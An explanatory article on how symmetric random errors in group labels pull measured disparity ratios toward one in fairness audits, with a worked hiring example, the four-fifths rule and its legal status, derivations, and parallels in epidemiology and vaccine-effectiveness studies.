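# How randomly flipped group labels bias measured disparity ratios in fairness audits

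## Disparity ratios, group labels and the random-flip model

A fairness audit checks whether a decision process, such as a hiring test, a lending rule or screening software, gives different groups different results. One common measure is the disparity ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's. Calculating it requires each person's outcome and group. Employers and lenders know the outcomes because they decided them, but the group labels come from forms, personnel files or guesses based on surnames, and some are wrong. Random errors turn each recorded group into a mixture of the two real groups. This moves the measured ratio toward one, which would mean equal rates, so a process with a serious disparity can look acceptable.

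### The ratio and a running example

Group 1 is the disadvantaged group and group 0 is the comparison group. The positive rate of group 1, r1, is the fraction of its members who receive the favourable outcome, and r0 is the same fraction for group 0. The true ratio is R = r1/r0. A value of one is parity, and a value below one means that group 1 fares worse. An auditor who has only a data file computes the recorded ratio, which is the same ratio calculated from the group labels in the file instead of people's true groups.

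Take an employer with 10,000 applicants:

| True group | Applicants | Accepted | Refused | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 0.30 |
| Group 0 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 0.50 |
| Both | 10,000 | 4,800 | 5,200 | 0.48 |

The true ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Group 1 makes up a tenth of the applicants, so the group share, written π, is 0.10.

A positive rate is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing among only the people for whom another holds. The employer accepted 300 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1, so P(accepted | group 1) = 300/1,000 = 0.30, where the bar means "given". Reversing the condition gives a different number, because 300 of the 4,800 accepted applicants belong to group 1, so P(group 1 | accepted) = 300/4,800 = 0.0625.

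The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor treats as favourable. Suppose one group's acceptance rate is 0.90 and the other's is 0.95. The ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.95, which looks close to parity, but the ratio of refusal rates is 0.10/0.05 = 2. In the running example, acceptance is the favourable outcome.

### The four-fifths threshold

A ratio such as 0.60 is usually compared with 0.8, a threshold from American employment law. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment, federal agencies issued differing guidance on tests for job applicants. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other agencies replaced that guidance with the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence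 of "adverse impact", and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths that way. In the running example, the threshold is 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40. The employer accepted 300 people from group 1 and would have had to accept 400 to reach it.

The agencies allowed exceptions to the threshold from the start. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual.

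Many software developers nonetheless treat 0.8 as the legal line. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, call this a plain mistake about the law. The relevant legal concept is disparate impact, which concerns practices that are neutral on their face but fall more heavily on one group. A plaintiff must first show such an effect. The employer may then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Congress set no numerical cutoff for any of these steps. The Supreme Court observed in 1988 that the four-fifths ratio had served courts only as a rule of thumb, and federal appeals courts have declined to make it the test. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

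Raghavan and Kim object that the four-fifths threshold takes account of the size of a gap but ignores how easily chance could have produced it. In their example, two firms each selected 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex, and the other had ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have fallen below four-fifths against men instead. This is why courts often turn to significance tests such as Fisher's exact test. (The running example does not have this problem, because its gap of 20 percentage points is about twelve standard errors wide.) As Raghavan and Kim note, the EEOC repeated in its technical guidance on hiring tools that use artificial intelligence, EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), that the ratio is no substitute for a test of statistical significance.

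### Its standing in late 2026

The federal government is now withdrawing from the Guidelines themselves. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department released the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the EEOC about the part of the 1964 Act that covers employment. The office concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers toward decisions based on race. It accepted that statistics may still be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have responded that the office mischaracterized how the standard of proof works and misread the statute, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate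 Impact* (2026).

An opinion of this kind guides executive agencies but does not repeal a regulation or bind a court. The EEOC has started the separate process of repeal. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) listed a final rule rescinding the interpretive part of the Guidelines, projected for November 2026 with effect from January 2027. By 20 October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the projected timetable holds, the EEOC's copy of the four-fifths provision will stay in force through the end of 2026.

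Rescission would leave Title VII and its disparate-impact test in place, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue under Title VII. The EEOC also said rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The Labor Department's own copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June 2026. The 0.8 threshold was always an enforcement convention, and auditors can still use it as a warning sign without the EEOC's backing.

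New York City uses the ratio for public disclosure instead. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP (2023), wrote the detailed rules, which took effect in July 2023. Auditors calculate a selection rate for each sex and each race or ethnicity category that employers report to the EEOC, then divide each rate by that of the most selected category. The city calls the result the impact ratio. For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, auditors use the share of each category scoring above the median. The 2023 rules set no passing mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 must publish the figure, and readers apply the 0.8 threshold themselves. Any error in the group labels carries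 over into the published ratio.

### Where group labels come from

Self-report is the most direct source of group labels. An applicant ticks a box for sex, race or ethnicity, and the employer stores the answer apart from the application. American employers have asked partly because the Guidelines call for records that disclose a selection procedure's impact by sex and by race or ethnic group. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported in June that the White House's regulatory office had extended approval for this record-keeping to June 2029, and advised federal contractors to keep collecting applicants' answers. However, the EEOC's agenda includes a proposal to end the requirement.

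Administrative records, such as personnel files, benefits enrolments, and school or government registers, are a second-hand source of group labels. Private employers with a hundred or more staff have had to file an annual report, the EEO-1, that counts employees by job category, sex and race. To compile these counts, an employer needs a label for each employee. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish this report and its companions. If that happens, some employers will probably stop keeping the labels, and auditors will rely more on voluntary answers and inference.

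When people have not been asked which group they belong to, analysts estimate it. American lenders, for example, are generally barred from asking about race outside mortgage lending. A widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, takes census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname, adjusts them for the make-up of the person's neighbourhood, and gives a probability for each group. An auditor who needs a single label often picks the most probable group. If that group's probability is 0.9 and well calibrated, the label is wrong for one in ten such people.

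Random errors get into these sources when a clerk presses the wrong key or misreads a code, or when a respondent hurries through a form and ticks a box without reading it. If a fraction c of people answer a two-option question by ticking at random, half of them pick the right box by luck, so the share of wrong labels is c/2. For example, 20% careless respondents produce 10% wrong labels. Some data holders also add errors on purpose to protect privacy, as in randomized response, which reports a wrong answer with a known probability.

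### The flip model

The simplest mathematical description of such errors treats each label as a biased coin toss. With probability f, the flip rate, a person's recorded label shows the other group, and with probability 1 − f it shows the right one. In symbols, for accepted and refused applicants alike:

P(label 0 | group 1, outcome) = P(label 1 | group 0, outcome) = f

The flip rate lies below one half. At exactly one half the labels would carry no information about the groups, and above it an auditor would do better to swap every label. The model covers only symmetric random flips and rests on three assumptions.

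Under the random-flip model, both groups have the same flip rate, so a member of group 1 is as likely to carry the wrong label as a member of group 0. The number of wrong labels can still differ between the groups. With f = 0.10 in the running example, about 100 people from group 1 are labeled as group 0, while about 900 people from group 0 are labeled as group 1. A form with one option already ticked would break the assumption of equal rates, because a person who skips the question is always recorded in the same group.

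The random-flip model assumes that one person's flip has no bearing on anyone else's. Careless answers plausibly meet this assumption, but a shifted column in a spreadsheet violates it. Whether flips are independent doesn't change the expected number of wrong labels, but it does change how much the actual number varies. Among the 1,000 members of group 1, independent flips at f = 0.10 give an expected 100 wrong labels, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If the labels instead flipped in blocks of 100, each whole block with probability 0.10, the expected number would still be 100, but the standard deviation would be about 95. Some files would have no wrong labels in group 1, and others would have 200 or 300.

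The random-flip model assumes that label errors are unrelated to the outcome within each true group, so accepted and refused people in the same group have the same chance of a wrong label. At f = 0.10, the expected errors in group 1 are 30 among the 300 accepted and 70 among the 700 refused, and in group 0 they are 450 among the accepted and 450 among the refused. The mislabelled members of each group therefore have the same positive rate as the whole group, which is 30/100 = 0.30 in group 1 and 450/900 = 0.50 in group 0. The recorded label can still be related to the outcome, and normally is, because it matches the true group most of the time. An employer that corrects the records of new hires but not those of rejected applicants violates the assumption, and errors of that sort can move the ratio in either direction.

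How well the model fits depends on where the labels came from. Noise added for privacy can be designed to satisfy all three assumptions. Careless form-filling comes close if people are equally careless across groups and outcomes, but an auditor can rarely check this from the file alone. Labels inferred from names and addresses fit worst. Inference tends to fail for particular kinds of people, such as members of a minority who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and where people live may be related to whether they get the job or the loan.

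### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists encountered this problem decades before anyone audited an algorithm. In their version, the group is an exposure, such as smoking, and the outcome is a disease. They divide the disease rate among exposed people by the rate among unexposed people and call the result the risk ratio, which has the same form as the disparity ratio. Some smokers tell the interviewer that they do not smoke, and some records are wrong. If such errors are equally common among people with and without the disease, epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification of exposure. Irwin Bross gave an early mathematical treatment in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), using tables laid out like the one for the 10,000 applicants.

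The epidemiologists' term "non-differential" is somewhat broader than the flip model. Misclassification can be non-differential even if smokers deny smoking far more often than non-smokers claim it, as long as neither error rate depends on whether the person has the disease. Symmetric random flips are the special case in which the two error rates are also equal, so a single number, f, describes all the label error.

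## How flipped labels pull the ratio toward one

Suppose one label in ten is wrong in the running example (f = 0.10). The employer's true ratio is 0.60, but an auditor who divides the recorded groups' acceptance rates gets about 0.80. The acceptances are the same, but some people are now counted in the wrong group, which greatly changes the acceptance rate of a small group.

### The running example in counts

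Counting the 100 mislabelled members of group 1 and the 900 of group 0 under their recorded labels gives these expected counts for the 10,000 applicants:

| Recorded label | True group | Applicants | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 900 | 270 | 630 |
| 1 | 0 | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| 1 | Both | 1,800 | 720 | 1,080 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0 | 0 | 8,100 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| 0 | Both | 8,200 | 4,080 | 4,120 |

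An auditor sees only the rows marked "Both". Recorded group 1 has a positive rate of 720/1,800 = 0.40, and recorded group 0 has a rate of 4,080/8,200 = 0.498. The recorded ratio is 0.40/0.498 = 0.804.

Almost all of the change in the ratio comes from group 1. Half of the people with label 1 really belong to group 0, and they raise group 1's measured rate from 0.30 to 0.40. Only 100 of the 8,200 people with label 0 really belong to group 1, and they lower group 0's measured rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. The measured ratio is just above the four-fifths threshold, although the true shortfall from parity, 0.40, is twice what the threshold allows.

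### The general formula

A person can end up with label 1 in two ways. Members of group 1 with correct labels make up (1 − f)π of the population, and members of group 0 with wrong labels make up f(1 − π). Adding them gives the recorded share of group 1:

recorded share = (1 − f)π + f(1 − π) = f + (1 − 2f)π

In the running example this is 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18, or 1,800 people in 10,000.

The next step is to find how mixed each recorded group is. The contamination share α is the fraction of recorded group 1 truly in group 0, and β is the fraction of recorded group 0 truly in group 1. Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around, gives both:

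α = P(label 1 | group 0) × P(group 0) / P(label 1) = f(1 − π) / recorded share

β = P(label 0 | group 1) × P(group 1) / P(label 0) = fπ / (1 − recorded share)

With the example's numbers, α = 0.09/0.18 = 0.50 and β = 0.01/0.82 = 0.012. α is much larger than f because a tenth of group 0 is as many people as nine tenths of group 1. Half the people with label 1 therefore have a wrong label, even though only one person in ten does overall. Similarly, an accurate screening test for a rare disease can produce as many false positives as true positives.

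Each recorded positive rate is then a weighted average of the two true rates:

recorded rate of group 1 = (1 − α)r1 + αr0

recorded rate of group 0 = βr1 + (1 − β)r0

This step relies on the model's assumption that mislabelled people have the same positive rate as the rest of their true group.

Dividing the recorded rate of group 1 by that of group 0, and then dividing top and bottom by r0, leaves a formula in R:

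recorded ratio = [(1 − α)R + α] / [βR + 1 − β]

For the employer, the top is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.80 and the bottom is 0.995, which gives 0.804 again.

The same result appears in work on training fair models from imperfect data. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, wrote it directly in terms of the flip rate and the group share. In the notation used here, their expression is:

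recorded ratio = [(1 − f)πR + f(1 − π)] / [fπR + (1 − f)(1 − π)] × (1 − recorded share) / recorded share

They also proved that as a noisy data set grows, the probability that its ratio lies within any chosen percentage of this value approaches one. With more data, the recorded ratio therefore tends toward 0.804 rather than 0.60.

### Why the ratio cannot cross one

Two subtractions show where the recorded ratio must lie:

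recorded ratio − R = (1 − R)(α + βR) / (βR + 1 − β)

1 − recorded ratio = (1 − R)(1 − α − β) / (βR + 1 − β)

The bottom of each fraction is positive, and so is α + βR once there are any flips. The remaining term is 1 − α − β, which works out as:

1 − α − β = (1 − 2f)π(1 − π) / [recorded share × (1 − recorded share)]

This is positive whenever f is below one half and both groups have members. If R is below one, both differences are therefore positive, and the recorded ratio lies strictly between R and one. If R is above one, both are negative, and the recorded ratio lies strictly between one and R. Apart from chance variation, symmetric random flips can therefore hide a disparity but cannot reverse its direction.

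At exact parity (R = 1), both subtractions give zero, so the recorded ratio is also one. Because 1 − α − β is not zero, the recorded ratio can equal one only if R does.

Flipped labels make even total exclusion look moderate. If the employer had refused all 1,000 applicants from group 1, recorded group 1 would still contain 450 accepted people from group 0. Its positive rate would be 450/1,800 = 0.25, against 4,050/8,200 = 0.494 for recorded group 0, and the recorded ratio would be 0.506. With these flips, true ratios from zero to one become recorded ratios from 0.506 to one. Celis and colleagues give a similar example with more errors. A classifier accepts everyone in a group that makes up two thirds of the population and no one in the other third. When a third of the labels flip, the recorded rates are 0.8 and 0.5, so a true ratio of zero becomes 0.625.

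More flips always pull harder. Both contamination shares rise with f, and when R is below one, a rise in either raises the recorded ratio. For the employer with 10,000 applicants, the formula gives:

| Flip rate f | α | β | Recorded rate, group 1 | Recorded rate, group 0 | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.317 | 0.500 | 0.634 |
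| 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.006 | 0.364 | 0.499 | 0.730 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.400 | 0.498 | 0.804 |
| 0.20 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.438 | 0.495 | 0.887 |
| 0.30 | 0.794 | 0.045 | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.935 |
| 0.40 | 0.857 | 0.069 | 0.471 | 0.486 | 0.970 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 1.000 |

The ratio rises fastest when the error rate is low. Increasing the error rate from zero to 5% adds 0.13 to the ratio, while increasing it from 40% to 50% adds only 0.03. Dismissing a 5% error rate as small would therefore be a serious mistake here.

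At f = 0.50, every label is a fair coin toss, so each recorded group is a random half of the applicants, with 2,400 acceptances among 5,000 people. The ratio is therefore one whatever the employer did, and no calculation on these labels can recover R.

The overall positive rate does not affect the bias, because the formula contains only R, α and β, and the contamination shares depend only on f and π. If the employer had half as many places and accepted 150 people from group 1 and 2,250 from group 0, the recorded rates at f = 0.10 would be 360/1,800 = 0.20 and 2,040/8,200 = 0.249, and the ratio would again be 0.804.

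### The difference in rates shrinks by a fixed factor

Some auditors subtract the two positive rates instead of dividing them. Subtracting the weighted averages gives a simpler result:

recorded difference = (1 − α − β) × true difference

In the running example, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 0.50 − 0.012 = 0.488, so a true gap of 20 percentage points becomes 9.8 points. The factor would be 1 − 2f, or 0.80, only if the two groups were the same size.

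Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, used this identity to train a model while keeping the gap between the groups' positive rates within a tolerance τ. According to their Theorem 2, the gap between the true groups is at most τ if and only if the gap between the recorded groups is at most τ(1 − α − β). With the example's flips, a developer who wants a true gap of no more than 5 percentage points has to hold the recorded gap to 2.4 points. Applying the 5-point limit to the recorded labels would allow a true gap of more than 10 points.

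The theorem also covers asymmetric flips. Lamy and colleagues assume only that each recorded group is a mixture of the true groups and that α + β is below one. If the sum is above one, swapping the two labels brings it below one. If it equals one, the labels carry no information about the true groups, as in the last row of the table.

They tried the method on COMPAS, a widely used data set for predicting which convicted people will reoffend. They flipped 15% of the race labels at random, trained models on the flipped labels and then measured the gap using the original labels. Models trained with the unadjusted tolerance strongly violated the limit. Those trained with the tightened tolerance came close to it, with a mild loss of accuracy. These results are averages over only three random splits of the data, but the theorem predicts the pattern.

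Theorem 2 also applies to equality of opportunity, which compares positive rates only among people who merit the positive outcome. α and β need recalculating because the groups may contain different proportions of such people. If 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 are qualified for the job, and flips are also unrelated to qualification, recorded group 1 contains 360 qualified people from group 1 and 540 from group 0. Its contamination share is therefore 0.60 instead of 0.50. In recorded group 0, 40 of the 4,900 qualified people belong to group 1. The factor falls from 0.49 to 0.39, so the same flips shrink the measured gap by a larger proportion among qualified applicants than among all applicants.

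### Parity with any number of groups

The result about exact parity holds for any number of groups, as Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) proved in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*. In their setting, people report their group through randomized response. Their Proposition 1 shows that a model whose decisions do not use the reported label treats the true groups exactly equally if and only if it treats the reported groups exactly equally. This holds for equal positive rates and several other standards, such as equal error rates.

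In their proof, the weights in these averages form a matrix that turns true rates into recorded rates. For two groups, the matrix has the rows (1 − α, α) and (β, 1 − β). Each row sums to one, so equal true rates produce equal recorded rates. The determinant is 1 − α − β, the same number that shrinks the difference. If it is not zero, the matrix has an inverse whose rows also sum to one, so equal recorded rates can come only from equal true rates.

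This is less reassuring in practice because the proposition describes exact equality in whole populations, and no real audit finds two rates that are exactly equal. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a simple measurement on the reported labels underestimates discrimination, and that naive use of fair-training methods can create an illusion of fairness. With enough data, an audit can still use flipped labels to detect whether a disparity exists, but it will get the size wrong. If decisions use the recorded label, the equivalence can fail altogether.

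### Why the ratio has no single factor

It would be convenient if flips shrank the ratio's distance from one by a constant, as they do with the difference. They do not, because that distance is itself a fraction:

1 − ratio = difference in rates / positive rate of group 0

The ratio's distance from one is the difference between the two groups' rates divided by r0. Flipped labels multiply that difference by 1 − α − β, whatever the true rates are. They also lower the denominator from r0 to r0 × [1 − β(1 − R)]. The distance from one is therefore multiplied by (1 − α − β) / [1 − β(1 − R)], which depends on the true ratio R.

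For the employer, the factor barely changes with R. Because β is only 0.012, it stays between 0.488 and 0.494 for every R from one down to zero. With two groups of equal size and f = 0.20, both contamination shares are 0.20 and the factor varies much more. It is 0.60 close to parity, 0.67 at a true ratio of 0.50 and 0.75 at a true ratio of zero. An auditor who took the factor from a mild disparity and used it to correct a severe one would overstate the severe disparity.

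Limiting the difference between two groups' positive rates does little to limit their ratio. Celis and colleagues point out that earlier methods for noisy labels mostly limited the difference, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the ratio. If the ratio is at least 0.8, the difference cannot exceed 0.2. But if one group's positive rate is 2% and the other's is zero, the difference is only 0.02, while the ratio is zero, its worst possible value.

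### Acceptances or refusals

An auditor can also compute the ratio from refusal rates. The true groups have refusal rates of 0.70 and 0.50, for a ratio of 1.40. The recorded groups have rates of 1,080/1,800 = 0.60 and 4,120/8,200 = 0.502, for a ratio of 1.19. The same formula applies, with the true refusal ratio in place of R, because the flips mix refused people in the same proportions as accepted ones.

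In this example the two ratios indicate similar disparities because the employer accepted half of group 0. They diverge when nearly everyone passes. EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers on the 1978 Guidelines, gives the example of a rule against applicants with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The ratio of selection rates is 0.90/0.96, or about 0.94, well above four-fifths. However, Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the agencies wrote that they would treat this as adverse impact.

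In the running example, group 1 is a tenth of the applicants and f = 0.10. The flips move the selection ratio from 0.94 to 0.97, a change that could be mistaken for rounding, but they cut the disqualification ratio from 2.5 to 1.7. The same wrong labels cause both changes, and the gap in percentage points shrinks to 0.488 times its original size whether the auditor counts selections or disqualifications.

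The choice between comparing passing rates and comparing failure rates has mattered in court. Between 1999 and 2006, the Boston police tested the hair of officers and cadets for cocaine. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit reported that 55 of 4,222 tests of black employees were positive, against 30 of 10,885 tests of white employees. The ratio of black to white passing rates is 0.99, and the ratio of failure rates is 4.7. Califano and Kappelman (2012) reported that the trial judge had refused to consider failure rates, reasoning that the four-fifths rule concerns selection and not exclusion. The appeals court vacated that judge's ruling on the disparate-impact claim. It called such competing descriptions unhelpful and relied on statistical significance instead.

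Nobody in the case argued that the race labels were wrong. But if a random 5% of them had been, the expected ratio of failure rates would have dropped from 4.7 to about 4.0, while the ratio of passing rates would have stayed at 0.99. When failures are rare, an auditor who looks only at passing rates will barely notice either the disparity or the bias from wrong labels.

Epidemiologists have long argued over the same choice. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) shows that switching to the opposite outcome changes only the sign of a difference in risks, but can reverse which of two populations has the larger relative effect. In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed counting deaths if a treatment lowers the risk and survivors if it raises the risk. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues revived this rule in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021).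 Either way the chosen ratio is below one, as the acceptance ratio is in the running example. But their defence of the rule rests on how treatments cause or prevent illness, so it gives an auditor little reason to prefer acceptances. Reporting both ratios, or the two rates themselves, seems safer.

### The same formula in vaccine studies

A study of vaccine effectiveness compares the disease risk of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and some vaccination records are wrong. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness*, derived the resulting bias. Their quantities correspond to those of an audit:

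| Fairness audit | Vaccine study |
|---|---|
| Group share π | Vaccination coverage |
| Positive rates r1 and r0 | Disease risks of vaccinated and unvaccinated people |
| Chance of a correct label in group 1 | Sensitivity (SE) |
| Chance of a correct label in group 0 | Specificity (SP) |
| 1 − R | Vaccine effectiveness |

In the audit's symbols, the recorded risks are:

recorded risk, vaccinated = [SE × πr1 + (1 − SP)(1 − π)r0] / [SE × π + (1 − SP)(1 − π)]

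recorded risk, unvaccinated = [(1 − SE)πr1 + SP(1 − π)r0] / [(1 − SE)π + SP(1 − π)]

When SE and SP both equal 1 − f, these expressions give the recorded positive rates under symmetric flips. For the employer, the rates are 0.40 and 0.498.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the bias with a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of disease from 15% to 4.5%, an effectiveness of 70%. If coverage is 10% and sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the formula gives a measured risk ratio of 0.80 instead of the true 0.30, and the vaccine appears to be 20% effective. They describe the bias as always negative, meaning that it lowers the apparent effectiveness and so moves the risk ratio toward one. They add that a single study can still err in either direction by chance.

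The ratio can move toward one even when the two error rates differ. In a Finnish study of influenza vaccination among people aged 65 and over, Baum and colleagues estimated that the national register missed about a fifth of vaccinated people, and assumed that it never listed an unvaccinated person as vaccinated. The risk ratio was 0.80 as recorded and 0.76 after allowing for the missing records.

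Their paper also corrects an easy mistake to make in an audit. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* (De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues, 2018) had omitted the denominators from its formulas for the recorded risks. For the employer, those formulas give 0.072 and 0.408, which are the fractions of all 10,000 applicants who were both accepted and recorded in each group (720 and 4,080 people), not the acceptance rates within the recorded groups. Their ratio is 0.176, which would mean that random flips had made the disparity look far worse.

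When no labels are flipped, any formula for the recorded ratio must give the true ratio, 0.60. The version without denominators instead gives 0.03/0.45, or 0.067, because its result depends on group 1's small size as well as on how the employer treats that group.

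## Group size and the four-fifths threshold

With 10% of labels flipped, half the applicants in the employer's recorded group 1 are mislabeled, because group 1 is only a tenth of the applicants. The same flip rate would distort the disparity ratio much less if the two groups were equally large, and far more if group 1 were a hundredth of the applicants. An auditor who knows only a file's 10% error rate can't tell whether its disparity ratio is roughly right or nearly meaningless.

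### Why small groups take in more wrong labels

Each group loses a fraction f of its members to the other label, so the larger group sends more people across. Among 10,000 people with f = 0.10, the expected numbers are:

| Group share π | Group 1 members with label 1 | Group 0 members with label 1 | Contamination share α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.92 |

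In the bottom row, only 100 people truly belong to group 1, but 1,080 people carry its label.

The pattern is easiest to see in odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Rearranging the formula for α gives:

α/(1 − α) = [f/(1 − f)] / [π/(1 − π)]

The left side is the ratio of wrong to correct labels in recorded group 1. It equals the odds of a flip divided by the odds of belonging to group 1. When the flip rate f equals group 1's true share π, the two odds are equal and half the labels in recorded group 1 are wrong, whether f and π are both 10% or both 1%.

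### The recorded ratio at different group sizes

The true ratio is 0.60 throughout this table:

| Group share π | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.10 | f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.606 | 0.633 | 0.667 | 0.739 |
| 10% | 0.634 | 0.730 | 0.804 | 0.887 |
| 1% | 0.800 | 0.936 | 0.967 | 0.985 |
| 90% | 0.621 | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.845 |

When a group makes up 1% of the population, randomly flipping 1% of all group labels raises the measured disparity ratio from 0.60 to 0.80. If the groups were equal in size, more than 20% of the labels would have to be flipped to produce the same increase.

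Group size also distorts comparisons between disparities. Suppose an employer's ratio is 0.80 for women, who are half of its applicants, and 0.30 for people with a characteristic that 1% of applicants share. If 5% of the labels for each characteristic are wrong, the recorded ratios are 0.82 and 0.89, so the far more serious disparity looks milder.

### When the disadvantaged group is the majority

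If group 1 is 90% of the applicants, mislabeling mostly affects the makeup of recorded group 0. At f = 0.10, half of recorded group 0 truly belongs to group 1, while only 1.2% of recorded group 1 truly belongs to group 0. These shares are reversed when group 1 is 10% of the applicants, but the recorded ratio is then 0.804 instead of 0.756.

The gap in positive rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9.8 whether group 1 or group 0 is the small group, but the ratio also depends on group 0's measured rate, which is the denominator. When group 1 is small, flips raise its measured rate from 0.30 to 0.40 and group 0's rate stays near 0.50, so the ratio is about 0.40/0.50. When group 0 is small, flips lower its measured rate from 0.50 to 0.40 and group 1's rate stays near 0.30, so the ratio is about 0.30/0.40. The second ratio is lower because a gap of 9.8 points is a larger fraction of 0.40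 than of 0.50.

The asymmetry grows with the disparity. If the employer refused everyone in group 1, the recorded ratio at f = 0.10 would be 0.506 when group 1 makes up a tenth of the applicants and 0.024 when it makes up nine tenths. In the second case, almost everyone with label 1 belongs to group 1, so the acceptance rate recorded for group 1 stays close to zero.

Group size also determines which errors matter. In the running example, suppose only members of group 0 can get a wrong label, still with probability 0.10. The recorded ratio is 0.789, close to the 0.804 that flips in both directions produce. If only members of group 1 can get a wrong label, the ratio is 0.603. Simulations by De Smedt and colleagues show the same pattern in vaccine studies. For influenza, with 10% of children vaccinated, recording unvaccinated children as vaccinated caused the largest bias, and recording vaccinated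 children as unvaccinated had a negligible effect. For whooping cough, with 95% vaccinated, recording vaccinated children as unvaccinated mattered most.

An auditor also needs to know whether an error rate is a share of a group's actual members or of the people recorded as members. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* (Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues, 2021) simulated studies of a drug that doubles the risk of some outcome. When the records missed a quarter of the drug's users, the measured risk ratio was 2.00 if 1% of people took the drug, 1.95 if 10% did and 1.86 if 25% did. When a quarter of the recorded users did not actually take the drug, the ratio was 1.75 however common the drug was.

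The second result does not depend on prevalence because an error rate among recorded users is already a contamination share. The equivalent in an audit is the error rate among people labelled group 1. For the employer, if 10% of those people are mislabelled, α = 0.10 and the recorded ratio is about 0.64. If 10% of all labels are wrong, α = 0.50 and the ratio is 0.80. The two kinds of error rate differ greatly when the group is rare. If 1% of people take a drug, wrongly recording one in 300 non-users as users makes about a quarter of the recorded users false.

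### How many flips it takes to pass

A system fails a threshold t if its true ratio R is below t. Flips carry it over the threshold when the recorded ratio reaches t:

[R + α(1 − R)] / [1 − β(1 − R)] ≥ t

Multiplying by the bottom of the fraction, collecting the terms in α and β, and dividing by 1 − R gives the condition:

α + tβ ≥ (t − R)/(1 − R)

The right side is the fraction of the distance from R to parity that lies below the threshold. For R = 0.60 and t = 0.80, it is 0.20/0.40 = 0.50, so flips must close half the distance to reach the threshold. The left side measures how far the flips close that distance. In the running example, it is 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.012 = 0.51, so the employer just passes.

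With equal groups, α and β both equal f, and the condition becomes 1.8f ≥ 0.50, or f of about 28%. For a small group 1, β is close to zero. Dropping it and using the odds formula gives an approximation:

f/(1 − f) ≥ [π/(1 − π)] × (t − R)/(1 − t)

For R = 0.60 and t = 0.80 the last factor is one, so the employer passes once the flip rate is about as large as the group share. The exact figure for a 10% share is slightly lower, at 9.7%, because β helps a little. These are the exact flip rates that lift various true ratios to 0.80:

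| True ratio R | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| 0.70 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 27.8% | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% | 13.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.30 | 39.7% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 44.4% | 26.9% | 3.9% |

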